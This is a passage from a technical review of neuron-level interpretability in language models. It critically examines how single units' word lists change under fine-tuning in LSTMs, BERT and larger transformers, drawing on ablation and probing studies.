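Unit 1360 was among the ten with the lowest distances. It preferred "no" in both corpora and "but" in the film reviews, and Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that it had learned to detect disagreement, which would help in judging sentiment. The plot also includes an opening bracket, the @ sign and "who", which do not signal disagreement. In the reviews the unit also preferred words such as "dorothy" and "shots". Rethmeier and colleagues were surprised that it adapted to film vocabulary without fine-tuning, but the unit itself had not changed.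 The new words only show how it was already disposed to respond, as with Meftah and colleagues' unit 169 on tweets.

### Fine-tuning on sentiment

For the final stage, Rethmeier and colleagues added a classifier that uses the hidden state at the end of a review to predict whether the review is positive. They fine-tuned the LSTM together with the classifier but kept the word vectors fixed. They also stopped training the model to predict the next word, so any change in the units had to come from the sentiment labels. They ended fine-tuning at an F1 score of about 80% on the test reviews, to study moderate fine-tuning before the model overfitted. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

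The model processed the same reviews before and after fine-tuning, so a change in a unit's preferred words could no longer come from a change of text. This time only 675 units were shared, about half as many as in the previous comparison. Another 85 units had preferred words only after fine-tuning.

That leaves $1{,}500 - 675 - 85 = 740$ units without preferred words after fine-tuning. Rethmeier and colleagues call all 740 "avoided", but by their own definition an avoided unit must have had words before. If 1,323 units had words in the reviews before fine-tuning, the layer divides up as follows:

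| Preferred words before | Preferred words after | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 675 |
| Yes | No | 648 |
| No | Yes | 85 |
| No | No | 92 |

So 648 units fell out of use, and 92 were never in use on the reviews. These counts may be slightly off, because the figure of 1,323 covers only units with words in both Wikipedia and the reviews. Any units with words only in the reviews would raise the first count and lower the second.

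#### The gained units

Rethmeier and colleagues printed the words of six of the 85 gained units, three with the highest activation mass and three with the lowest, after removing very common words:

| Unit | Activation mass | Some preferred words |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,307.42 | great, james, superb, famous, strange |
| 1210 | 501.97 | original, overall, good, real, some |
| 125 | 299.12 | more, two, best, one, few |
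| 1289 | 7.92 | terrific, dull, essential, celia, unbelievable |
| 372 | 4.18 | walter |
| 688 | 0.48 | archer |

Words of praise and blame appear in several lists, as expected after training on sentiment. The interpretations of the smallest units go too far. Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that unit 372 detects reviews of the television series *Breaking Bad*, whose main character is called Walter, but the name could also refer to, say, the actor Walter Matthau. They also suggest that unit 688 may detect the animated series *Archer*. An LSTM unit can reach almost 1 on a single word, so a total of 0.48 for "archer" may come from one occurrence in the whole corpus.

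They also conclude that fine-tuning added new knowledge to these 85 units. There is another possible explanation, because units compete for words. Suppose that unit A has an activation of 0.6 at "superb" both before and after fine-tuning, while unit B falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The word passes from B to A. If neither unit has any other words, TX-Ray classes A as gained and B as avoided, although A has not changed. The lists cannot show how many of the 85 units acquired a new response and how many gained words only because other units' activations fell. Meftah and colleagues' charge would help, since it compares a unit's activations with its own earlier ones at every word.

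#### Units 47 and 877

Unit 47 was among the ten shared units with the highest distances after fine-tuning. Its plot contains only the words "tempest" and "bible". Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that the unit either forgot what it had learned or took on a new role because of the labels, but two words are too few to support either explanation.

TX-Ray uses unit 877 as its example of a low distance. It describes the unit's nine words before fine-tuning as noticeably related to war, and several of its 15 words afterwards as suited to film reviews. The plotted words include "army" and "general" as well as "original" and "renowned". The paper says in one place that the unit transferred its knowledge better than unit 47, and in another that it shows limited transfer despite the low distance. It also suggests, only as a hypothesis to investigate, that fine-tuning turned the unit into a detector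 of sentiment about films.

A rough calculation shows what "low" can mean here. If a unit has nine equally weighted words, keeps them all and adds six more with the same weight, the distance is

$$\sqrt{1 - \sqrt{9/15}} \approx 0.47.$$

Unit 877 probably did not keep all nine words. Its distance must have been closer to the middle of the scale than to zero, unless a few of the words it kept had most of the weight. Even a unit that Rethmeier and colleagues chose to illustrate stability may have changed a good deal.

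#### A more concentrated layer

Across the 675 shared units, the average number of preferred words rose by 4.62%, while the number of different parts of speech among them fell by 32.83%. Across all 1,500 units, the number of preferred words fell by 42.53%, mainly because many units had none left. After fine-tuning, 20 units accounted for 83.12% of the activation mass. Rethmeier and colleagues conclude that learning from labels makes the model's activations sparser.

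A change in this direction makes sense because a model that predicts the next word needs detailed information at every position, whereas the classifier uses only the final hidden state to choose between two answers. But the figures show only that fewer units had the highest activation. The other units may have become inactive, or they may have stayed almost as active as before, just below the top 20. Rethmeier and colleagues also did not run the fine-tuned model on WikiText-2 again, so it is unclear how much it had forgotten about Wikipedia.

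### Removing groups of units

To test whether these categories matter to the classifier, Rethmeier and colleagues removed four groups of units from the fine-tuned model, one group at a time. The changes below are percentages of the original F1 score. That score was about 80 on the test set, so a 1% change there is about 0.8 points.

| Units removed | Share of activation mass (%) | Change in training F1 (%) | Change in test F1 (%) |
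|---|---|---|---|
| 740 without preferred words | 0 | +3.65 | +2.80 |
| 20 with the lowest activation mass | 0.004 | −3.79 | 0.00 |
| 20 with the highest activation mass | 83.12 | −4.99 | −1.43 |
| 85 gained | 3.006 | −3.71 | −3.87 |

The classifier did slightly better after the 740 units were removed, using only the other 760. Rethmeier and colleagues infer that the 740 had added noise and that the smaller model generalised better. They compare this with research on "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that can perform as well as the whole, although in that research the small part is retrained from its initial weights.

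Better generalisation is not the obvious explanation, because the training score rose even more than the test score. A model that overfits less would normally gain on the test set while gaining little or losing on the training set. A misplaced cut-off could explain both gains. The classifier calls a review positive if

$$b + \sum_j w_j h_j > 0,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ at the end of the review, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. If the 740 units together contributed about the same amount to every review, removing them had the same effect as changing $b$. Rethmeier and colleagues had deliberately stopped training early, so $b$ may not have reached its best value. Adjusting $b$ in the full model would test this. Removing 740 units at random would also show whether TX-Ray had picked out dispensable units or whether the model could spare almost any half of its layer.

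The 20 units with the lowest activation mass had one preferred word each. Rethmeier and colleagues conclude that these units had overfitted to the training reviews, since removing them lowered only the training score. But such rare words seem unlikely to have so large an effect. If the model read 400,000 words, the activation mass of the whole layer was at most 400,000, and the 20 units' 0.004% share was at most 16. They were probably the most active units at no more than a few dozen words. The 3.79% fall in the training score is about three points of F1, or hundreds of changed predictions on IMDB's 25,000 training reviews. If the measurement is right, the units must have influenced many reviews in which they were never the most active. This is evidence that the words where a unit is the most active are a poor guide to where it affects predictions.

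The 20 most active units support the same conclusion. They had more than four fifths of the activation mass, about 20,000 times as much as the 20 least active units, but removing them lowered the training score by only a little more and the test score by just 1.43%. Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that other units duplicated some of the information in these 20. Donnelly and Roegiest similarly found that a classifier without the sentiment unit was almost as accurate as one with it.

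Removing the 85 gained units caused the largest fall in the test score, which supports the claim that they contributed to the task, whether or not their responses had changed. Rethmeier and colleagues argue that knowledge learned only from the labels was not duplicated elsewhere in the layer, unlike the knowledge in units already in use after pretraining. However, they removed 85 units in this test and only 20 in each of the other two. The fall per unit was about 0.05% for the gained units and 0.07% for the 20 most active ones. These averages are crude, because the effects of removing several units may not add up, but they give no reason to think that a gained unit was harder to replace. Removing 85 shared units with a similar activation mass would have been a fairer comparison.

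All four results come from one small model. Rethmeier and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error, so they seem to have trained it only once. A different random start could plausibly shift an F1 score by a point or so, as much as the test score fell after removing the 20 most active units. The improvement from removing the 740 units and the fall from removing the 85 are larger, but they also need repeating before anyone can treat them as typical of fine-tuning.

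### The same idea in a translation model

Saxena applied TX-Ray to a translation model with 512 hidden units in its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. The model first learned to reproduce English sentences, then to translate them into German, French and Spanish, one language after another, with 40,000 sentence pairs for each. Saxena argued that forcing a translation model to rely on sparse connections only lowers its performance, so he used all of a unit's activations, positive and negative, instead of only the highest. He added up each unit's activations and measured change by subtracting the sum before a step from the sum after it, because the Hellinger distance can compare only probability distributions.

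This measure led the thesis to misidentify which units changed most and least in the step from English to German. It lists unit 322 as the most changed and unit 65 as the least, but the sum for unit 65 went from −3,465 to 3,854, a change more than six times as large as that for unit 322, which went from 1,129 to −3. Saxena probably made this mistake by ranking the differences with their signs, which put a large change in one direction at the bottom of the ranking.

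The thesis also repeated the test of removing units that never have the highest activation. Before each new language, Saxena set the weights of these "dead" units to zero in the model trained so far. For comparison, other versions lost the 51 units with the lowest or the highest summed activation. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 1:

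| Units removed before each step | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2133 | 0.2055 | 0.2308 |
| Never the most active | 0.0535 | 0.0638 | 0.0865 |
| 51 with the lowest sum | 0.1993 | 0.1732 | 0.1432 |
| 51 with the highest sum | 0.1096 | 0.0960 | 0.0452 |

Removing the "dead" units cut the German score by three quarters, whereas removing the corresponding units from the film-review model had raised its score. Saxena attributes the difference to the number of possible answers, since a translation model chooses each word from a whole vocabulary and the review classifier chooses between two labels. With so many possible answers, the translation model may need nearly all of its 512 units. The result also shows that units which are never the most active can hold much useful information. The comparison with the other rows is less clear, because the number of "dead" units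 may have been much larger than 51.

In their talk, Rethmeier and colleagues discussed the thesis's findings and were more cautious about removing units than in the original study. They called removal "forced forgetting", expected it to harm performance on text beyond the test set, and asked whether it helps only when a model has far more units than its task requires. The film-review classifier fits that condition, since it has 1,500 units trained to predict words and only has to answer one yes-or-no question.

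## One unit read on several corpora

Meftah and colleagues' unit 169 appeared to switch from responding to proper nouns to responding to capitalised words, but most of that change came from replacing news with tweets. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a much more striking form of the same effect in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, where a BERT unit could seem to represent one clear theme on one corpus and something unrelated on another, without any training in between.

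A study of transfer therefore has to separate the effect of new text from the effect of new training. This requires four lists for each unit, made by running the model on both source and target text before and after fine-tuning. The tweet study and TX-Ray include only three, omitting the fine-tuned model on source text, so their results don't show whether a unit lost its old response or the target text just lacked the words that trigger it.

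### Three themes for one unit

BERT adds a special marker to the start of every text, and its last layer outputs 768 numbers for that marker. Researchers often use these numbers to summarise the whole text. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of the 768 positions as a unit, so their top-k lists contain whole sentences instead of words. They used the released model without fine-tuning.

They ran it over 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items randomly sampled from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

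On Quora, three of the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Those sentences alone would probably suggest a unit for song titles. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences included one about a pilot who rammed a German bomber on 15 September 1940 and another about a record contract announced on 20 August 2010. These suggest a unit for historical events, or for sentences that begin with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pull a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

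### Units, random directions and random sentences

To find out whether unit 221 was typical, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked other units at random and looked for patterns in the ten sentences that activated each one most. A pattern could be any shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

They also made lists for random directions. A direction $v$ gives each unit a weight, and a sentence's score is the weighted sum of its 768 activations $x_j$:

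$$\langle x, v \rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{768} v_j x_j.$$

A single unit is a mixture in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. If BERT stored its concepts in single units, lists for random mixtures of units should be harder to interpret than lists for the units themselves.

As a baseline, they drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two team members judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were highly activating or random.

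| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a unit | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The annotators did not just imagine the patterns in the first two rows, since they found far fewer in sets of ten random sentences. The few patterns they found there covered 5.1 sentences on average. But random directions were as easy to interpret as units, and their patterns covered about as many sentences, 6.9 on average compared with 6.8 for units. The test used few sets, so it could have missed a moderate difference between units and random directions. Still, a readable list is weak evidence that a unit is a natural building block of the model, because an arbitrary mixture of units can produce one too.

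Units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora, after the team merged patterns with the same meaning. The results contain 25 unit lists, split five, eight, six and six across the corpora, so at most five units can have a list from every corpus. The average therefore either comes from a handful of units or includes annotations beyond these 25 lists. The team also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believes the effect occurs there too.

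### Why the lists differ

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources: the corpora, the way BERT arranges sentences, and the annotators.

The four corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, and a linear classifier could distinguish most of them using only the sentence vectors. A top-k list ranks sentences by just one of those dimensions, and the top sentences from Quora and from novels each remain in their own corpus's region. The two groups can therefore have similar values for unit 221 and still be far apart in the rest of the space.

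The unit's activation values often differed between corpora too. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of corpora, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten values from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other. Printing the activations in each list, or pooling the corpora into one list, would show which of the competing themes activates the unit most strongly. Meftah and colleagues' figures omit the activations, so readers cannot make this comparison for their news and tweet lists.

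Separate regions explain why the themes differ, but not why each list has a theme at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues' answer is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If one question about a song has an extreme value on some coordinate, its neighbours probably do too, and they fill up the list. To test this, they took the ten top sentences for a direction and collected two sets of similarity scores: between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the full space, and among the top sentences themselves. They made a histogram of each set. With $p_b$ and $q_b$ as the heights of bar $b$ in the two histograms, they measured the overlap as

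$$L = \frac{\sum_b \min(p_b, q_b)}{\sum_b \max(p_b, q_b)},$$

which is 1 if the histograms coincide and 0 if they are entirely separate. Lists with a pattern had an average overlap of 0.026, and lists without one had 0.010. The difference is statistically clear over all the corpora together, though not in each of the two Wikipedia collections alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come primarily from local similarity. That is too strong for scores so close to zero, which show that local similarity contributes but not that it is the main cause.

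Unusual sentences add to the problem. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all places in the units' lists. A theme such as nested quotation marks may therefore reflect a few odd sentences more than any of the units they activate. However, the illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

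The annotators also differed in how readily they found patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 in 25.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept. A global concept has a direction along which sentences become more likely to express it, whatever the starting point. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region occupied by one corpus. A local concept has no such direction, but its sentences form a cluster, so a sentence about mathematics has other mathematical sentences around it.

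A top-k list cannot distinguish the three because it includes only the highest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked at the whole range, using single words to stand in for concepts. For each unit, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal groups and counted how often a word occurred in each. On Quora, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of unit 275 rose. Five different counts can come in $5! = 120$ orders, and only two of these are steadily increasing or decreasing, so chance would produce a steady trend in about 1.7% of cases.

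The test covered 915 words that were common in all four corpora. Within a single corpus, between 22.7% and 29.6% of the unit-word pairs had a steady trend. Only 1.9% had one in all four corpora, or about one in fourteen of the single-corpus trends. With 768 units and 915 words there are 702,720 pairs, so 1.9% is about 13,400 pairs. If the orders were random and independent across the corpora, the expected number would be less than one.

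BERT's units therefore have some stable associations, but these are very different from song titles. The tokens with the most trends were the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was", which reflect grammar and sentence type more than topic.

Only a global concept justifies saying that a unit "detects" the same thing in source and target text. A dataset-level concept can disappear when the text changes, even if the weights are frozen. A local concept can fill a unit's list of top examples without being what the unit responds to in general.

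A unit may also respond to several things in its own right. Suppose that its activation is approximately

$$h(x) = a_1 c_1(x) + a_2 c_2(x) + \dots,$$

where $c_k(x)$ measures how strongly concept $k$ is present in the text $x$ and $a_k$ is the unit's sensitivity to it. If $c_1$ is song titles and $c_2$ is dates, a corpus full of questions about music will produce a list of songs, and an encyclopedia will produce a list of dated events. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Both lists are then correct but incomplete, and "illusion" is a little harsh. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that with ten concepts in the mixture, the ten top sentences might each express a different one, and the list would seem to have no pattern.

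### The missing comparison

The two studies of transfer in recurrent models compared lists from the following combinations:

| | Source text | Target text |
|---|---|---|
| **Before fine-tuning** | News tagger on news; TX-Ray's model on Wikipedia | News tagger on tweets; TX-Ray's model on film reviews |
| **After fine-tuning** | Missing from both studies | Fine-tuned tagger on tweets; TX-Ray's fine-tuned model on film reviews |

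Only the text differs between the cells in the top row, which is the comparison Bolukbasi and colleagues made, and only the weights differ between the cells in the right-hand column. The description of unit 169 comes from the diagonal comparison, between the pretrained model on source text and the fine-tuned model on target text, where both differ.

The right-hand column is a fair test of what fine-tuning did to a unit's response to the target text. It cannot show what happened to the response that the unit had on the source text. Suppose that a unit of a news tagger responds to "shares" in the financial sense, as in "shares fell", but not to the verb in "she shares a photo". If the tweets contain only the verb, the unit's average activation at "shares" might be:

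| | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| **Before fine-tuning** | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **After fine-tuning** | ? | 0.1 |

The three known values don't show whether the old response survived fine-tuning. If the missing value is 0.8, the response is intact but the tweets never trigger it, whereas 0.1 would mean that fine-tuning has erased it. That could easily happen, because erasing the response would not have increased the tagger's loss on any tweet in the training data.

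Rethmeier and colleagues state that training on labels causes "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier knowledge while learning something new. Many units did lose their preferred words in the film reviews, but showing forgetting would also require running the fine-tuned model over Wikipedia, which Rethmeier and colleagues did not do. A unit that no longer has the highest activation at any word in a film review might still respond to its old words in an encyclopedia article. TX-Ray counts only the most active unit at each word, so a good test would also record every unit's activations.

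Meftah and colleagues make roughly the opposite claim, that units keep too much of what they learned from news. Here too the fine-tuned tagger's response to news would help. If unit 169 still responds to "George" and "Washington" in news as it did before, it has kept its old response in full. If it now responds only weakly to them but still responds to "Man" in tweets, then fine-tuning did change it, and the persistence on tweets needs a narrower explanation than a general resistance to change. Charge has the same gap, because they calculated it only on tweets. Writing $r$ for a unit's correlation with its former self, one would want both

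$$r_{\text{target}} = \text{corr}\left(h^{\text{after}}, h^{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{tweets}} \quad \text{and} \quad r_{\text{source}} = \text{corr}\left(h^{\text{after}}, h^{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{news}}.$$

A unit with a low $r_{\text{target}}$ and a high $r_{\text{source}}$ has adapted to tweets while keeping its old role. A unit with low values for both has changed more generally.

This would have taken very little work, since both teams already had the source text and the fine-tuned model and needed only to run the text through the model. Because lists vary so much between corpora, a third kind of text that belongs to neither stage of training would also be worth adding. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they tested every one of their image networks on one separate set of labelled images.

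The fourth combination would still not show whether the model uses a response that survives fine-tuning. The fine-tuned tagger has a new output layer, which could give no weight to a unit that still responds perfectly to names in news.

### The 2026 case for single units

The BERT result helped turn researchers away from single units. In late 2026, several of them argued that the field had given up too early. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most units in modern language models have one understandable job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

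Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata treats a unit's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". This makes sense for the same reason that Meftah and colleagues listed both ends of an LSTM unit's range. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing. For instance, a unit for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

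Some responses that seemed unrelated had a common cause that the researchers' tools had missed. The *Titanic* unit often responded where the next word was "boat", which a tool that examined only the preceding text could not detect. Other responses developed from earlier ones during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If responses also develop this way during fine-tuning, a unit's word lists from before and after could have nothing in common even though one response developed gradually from the other. A distance between lists, such as TX-Ray's, would count this as a complete change.

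The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from a different Qwen model, which sends each word through a few of many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those sub-networks at each word raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each unit, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether a unit would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is easier than telling the right passages from similar ones, but the agents could also use the descriptions to write new text that activated units more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion words and word pieces. This improves on reading ten sentences and guessing, because the description has to work on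 text that was not used to write it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, respond to the objection that a unit's explanation changes with the dataset by looking at what the unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One unit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the unit made the model more likely to produce "John". The inputs alone look like a mixture of unrelated topics, and an automated description of them did not mention the name.

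For unit 221, this suggests that songs, dates and objects pulled from pockets might share an effect on later computation that is not visible in the sentences themselves, though nobody has shown that they do. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and they tested their hypotheses by switching units off or moving their output to other layers. The 1% figure covers only concepts contributed at the same time, so a unit could still contribute one concept in news and another in tweets.

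Other researchers doubt the broader claims. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the test of switching off weak activations on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units at each word, down from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of units needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining each prediction may therefore involve more units, even if each unit is easy to describe.

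The choice of corpus also remains a problem. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people study models partly to anticipate their behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary web text may not hold in those situations, which include a move to a new domain.

### Whether the new evidence applies to BERT and LSTM units

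The 2026 studies and the BERT study use the word "neuron" for different things. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network, the MLP, which computes several thousand hidden values, applies a nonlinear function and combines the results again. The new studies examine these hidden values. If $h_j$ is one of them and $w_j$ is its fixed vector of output weights, the MLP adds

$$\sum_j h_j w_j$$

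to the running vector that passes from layer to layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined single coordinates of that running vector, after the last layer. Leaving aside some rescaling, coordinate 221 is a sum of small contributions from thousands of hidden units and from the other parts of every layer. The hidden units could all have simple jobs while coordinate 221 remained an arbitrary mixture of their outputs. The 2026 results therefore do not contradict the BERT result, and they do not rescue single coordinates of BERT's output.

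A later test on BERT's own layer outputs suggests the opposite. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) revived Erhan and colleagues' idea of constructing the input that a unit responds to most. Because words can't change gradually, they let the input be any blend of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary. For 924 units across the 12 layers, the best blend produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best single word. The blends did not resemble words either. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word averaged 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". The input came close in meaning to a word only when Baeumel and colleagues optimised it for 250 to 450 units together.

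The 3% figure exaggerates how badly word lists fail. BERT never receives such blends in normal use, so a unit's response to them may be unrelated to its response to text. The inputs were also only one word long, so the test missed any response to phrases. But the results are consistent with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that single units were no easier to interpret than random directions.

LSTM units are harder to classify. As with the MLP's hidden units, nonlinear functions act on each one separately, which is why Radford and colleagues thought an LSTM might align its features with single units. LSTM units also have fixed output weights, so Shone and Dunlap's approach would be easy to apply to Meftah and colleagues' tagger. A researcher could list the tags that each unit favours beside the words that activate it. Comparing units before and after transfer would be less direct, because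 the fine-tuned tagger has a new output layer with different tags, and because each hidden value also feeds back into all the other units at the next word.

None of the 2026 studies tested an LSTM, and a tagger with 200 units is a very different model from one with billions of weights. Bolukbasi and colleagues' control could help to show whether the tagger's units deserve individual attention. A researcher would take many random mixtures of the 200 units, list the ten words that activate each mixture most on news and on tweets, and ask people who don't know which lists are which to look for patterns. If the mixtures' lists are as readable as those of unit 169, the readability of that unit's list is no reason to think that the tagger stores its knowledge of capital letters there.

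## Which units change and which matter in larger fine-tuned models

TX-Ray grouped units by how fine-tuning had changed their word lists, then removed whole groups to find out which ones the classifier needed. Researchers have since studied which units change and which matter in transformers, which have thousands or hundreds of thousands of units. Their results suggest that change is an unreliable guide to importance. A fine-tuned model can work without some of the units that changed most, and some of the units it does need were just as essential before fine-tuning.

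### Grammar in the highest- and lowest-ranked units

*How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) compared BERT with two similar transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet, before and after fine-tuning on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST), deciding whether a sentence follows from another (MNLI) or answers a question (QNLI), and rating how similar two sentences are (STS).

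Instead of listing words, they ranked units by the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues had done for LSTMs. Each model had 13 layers of 768 units, or 9,984 units in total. The probe received all of them and learned to predict each word's part of speech by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2,$$

where $z_i$ holds the activations at word $i$, $t_i$ is the correct tag and $\theta$ is the classifier's weights. The first penalty concentrates the weight on a few units, and the second spreads it over units that carry overlapping information. Durrani and colleagues then measured how well a classifier could do with only the top 5% of units, about 500, or only the bottom 5%:

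| Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | BERT, top | BERT, bottom | RoBERTa, top | RoBERTa, bottom | XLNet, top | XLNet, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.0 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| After STS | 95.9 | 94.6 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 95.1 | 88.1 |
| After SST | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.6 | 60.4 | 95.0 | 35.2 |
| After MNLI | 95.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 84.8 | 94.9 | 41.1 |
| After QNLI | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 84.3 | 94.7 | 10.3 |

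Before fine-tuning, even the lowest-ranked units were enough to tag more than 91% of words correctly, so low-ranked units were redundant rather than uninformative. Fine-tuning XLNet on QNLI reduced that figure to 10.3%, while BERT's hardly changed. Accuracy with the top units fell by less than two points in every case, so all three models still contained the information. Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made it less widely distributed in RoBERTa and XLNet.

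Probes of single layers showed a similar pattern. BERT kept its grammatical information up to layer 9, but RoBERTa and XLNet started to lose it around layer 5. In the upper layers, probe accuracy fell by more than 35% for RoBERTa and 70% for XLNet. So Merchant and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning preserves nearly all of BERT's linguistic knowledge doesn't extend even to models built much like BERT.

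The collapse of the bottom 5% may reflect the same result. Five per cent of the units is fewer than the 768 in one layer, so if fine-tuning removes part-of-speech information from XLNet's last layer, the entire bottom 5% could come from that layer. The table would then reflect the loss of information from one layer, not a change in how information is distributed across the model's units.

Durrani and colleagues also write that fine-tuning relocated the important units from higher layers to lower ones. This describes a change in how the units rank. If units in the upper layers lose grammatical information, units in the lower layers rise in the ranking even if their own responses stay the same. TX-Ray's "gained" units had the same ambiguity.

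To find out whether the tasks depend on this information, Durrani and colleagues removed the top six or the bottom six layers. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Layers removed | SST | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, top six | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| BERT, bottom six | 4.3 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| RoBERTa, top six | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa, bottom six | 8.5 | 24.8 | 28.0 |
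| XLNet, top six | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| XLNet, bottom six | 6.4 | 17.9 | 7.4 |

They explain RoBERTa's large losses by its grammatical knowledge, which survives mainly in the lower layers, whereas BERT has a second copy in higher layers. XLNet's result on QNLI is a problem for this explanation. XLNet lost more grammatical information from its low-ranked units than any other model in the study, so it should depend heavily on its lower layers, yet removing them reduced its performance by exactly as much as BERT's. Lower layers also supply the input for every layer above them, so removing them can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to grammar.

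### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, raised two objections to rankings of this kind. When the same classifier is used to rank the units and to test the ranking, researchers can't separate the quality of the ranking from that of the classifier. The classifier also finds information that the units encode but the model may never use.

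They tested the first objection on multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa that had not been fine-tuned. They paired two classifiers with several rankings, including random and deliberately reversed ones, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. This was partly because the stronger classifier tended to memorise which words had which labels. Memorising is especially useful for parts of speech, because words like "the" nearly always have the same tag.

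The rankings had some value, since high-ranked units generally predicted the property better than random ones, and random ones better than low-ranked ones. The objection also weakens the contrast between BERT and XLNet only to a limited extent. Durrani and colleagues used the same type of classifier throughout and checked it for memorisation, so a flaw in the classifier would not easily explain why one model changed and the other didn't.

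The second objection is more serious for them. To test whether a model uses what its units encode, Antverg and Belinkov altered the units and observed which word the model then produced. Setting units to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. They had more success when they pushed the units towards another value of the property. To change a verb from present to past, for instance, they replaced each selected activation $h_j$ with

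$$h_j + \alpha_j \left(q_j^{\text{past}} - q_j^{\text{present}}\right),$$

where $q_j$ is the unit's average activation on words of each tense and $\alpha_j$ is larger for higher-ranked units. A successful change turns "makes" into "made" and not into "prepared".

In layer 2, pushing 50 units for Spanish gender produced the right word with the wrong gender 37% of the time. Zeroing 50 units chosen in the same way never did, and changed only 1% of the outputs. Zeroing can therefore make units look irrelevant when other units carry the same information. Pushing can make units look more important than they are, because $\alpha_j$ went up to 8, which moved the highest-ranked units by eight times the normal difference between the two values. A shift that large can change the output even if the unit doesn't normally influence it.

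The best ranking for this purpose sorted units by the difference between their average activations for the two values, without using a classifier. For English tense in layer 2, it needed 30 units to produce the intended error 38% of the time, while the ranking that Durrani and colleagues used needed 60 units to reach 39%. The units a probe ranks highest can therefore affect the model's output, but they are not necessarily the ones that affect it most.

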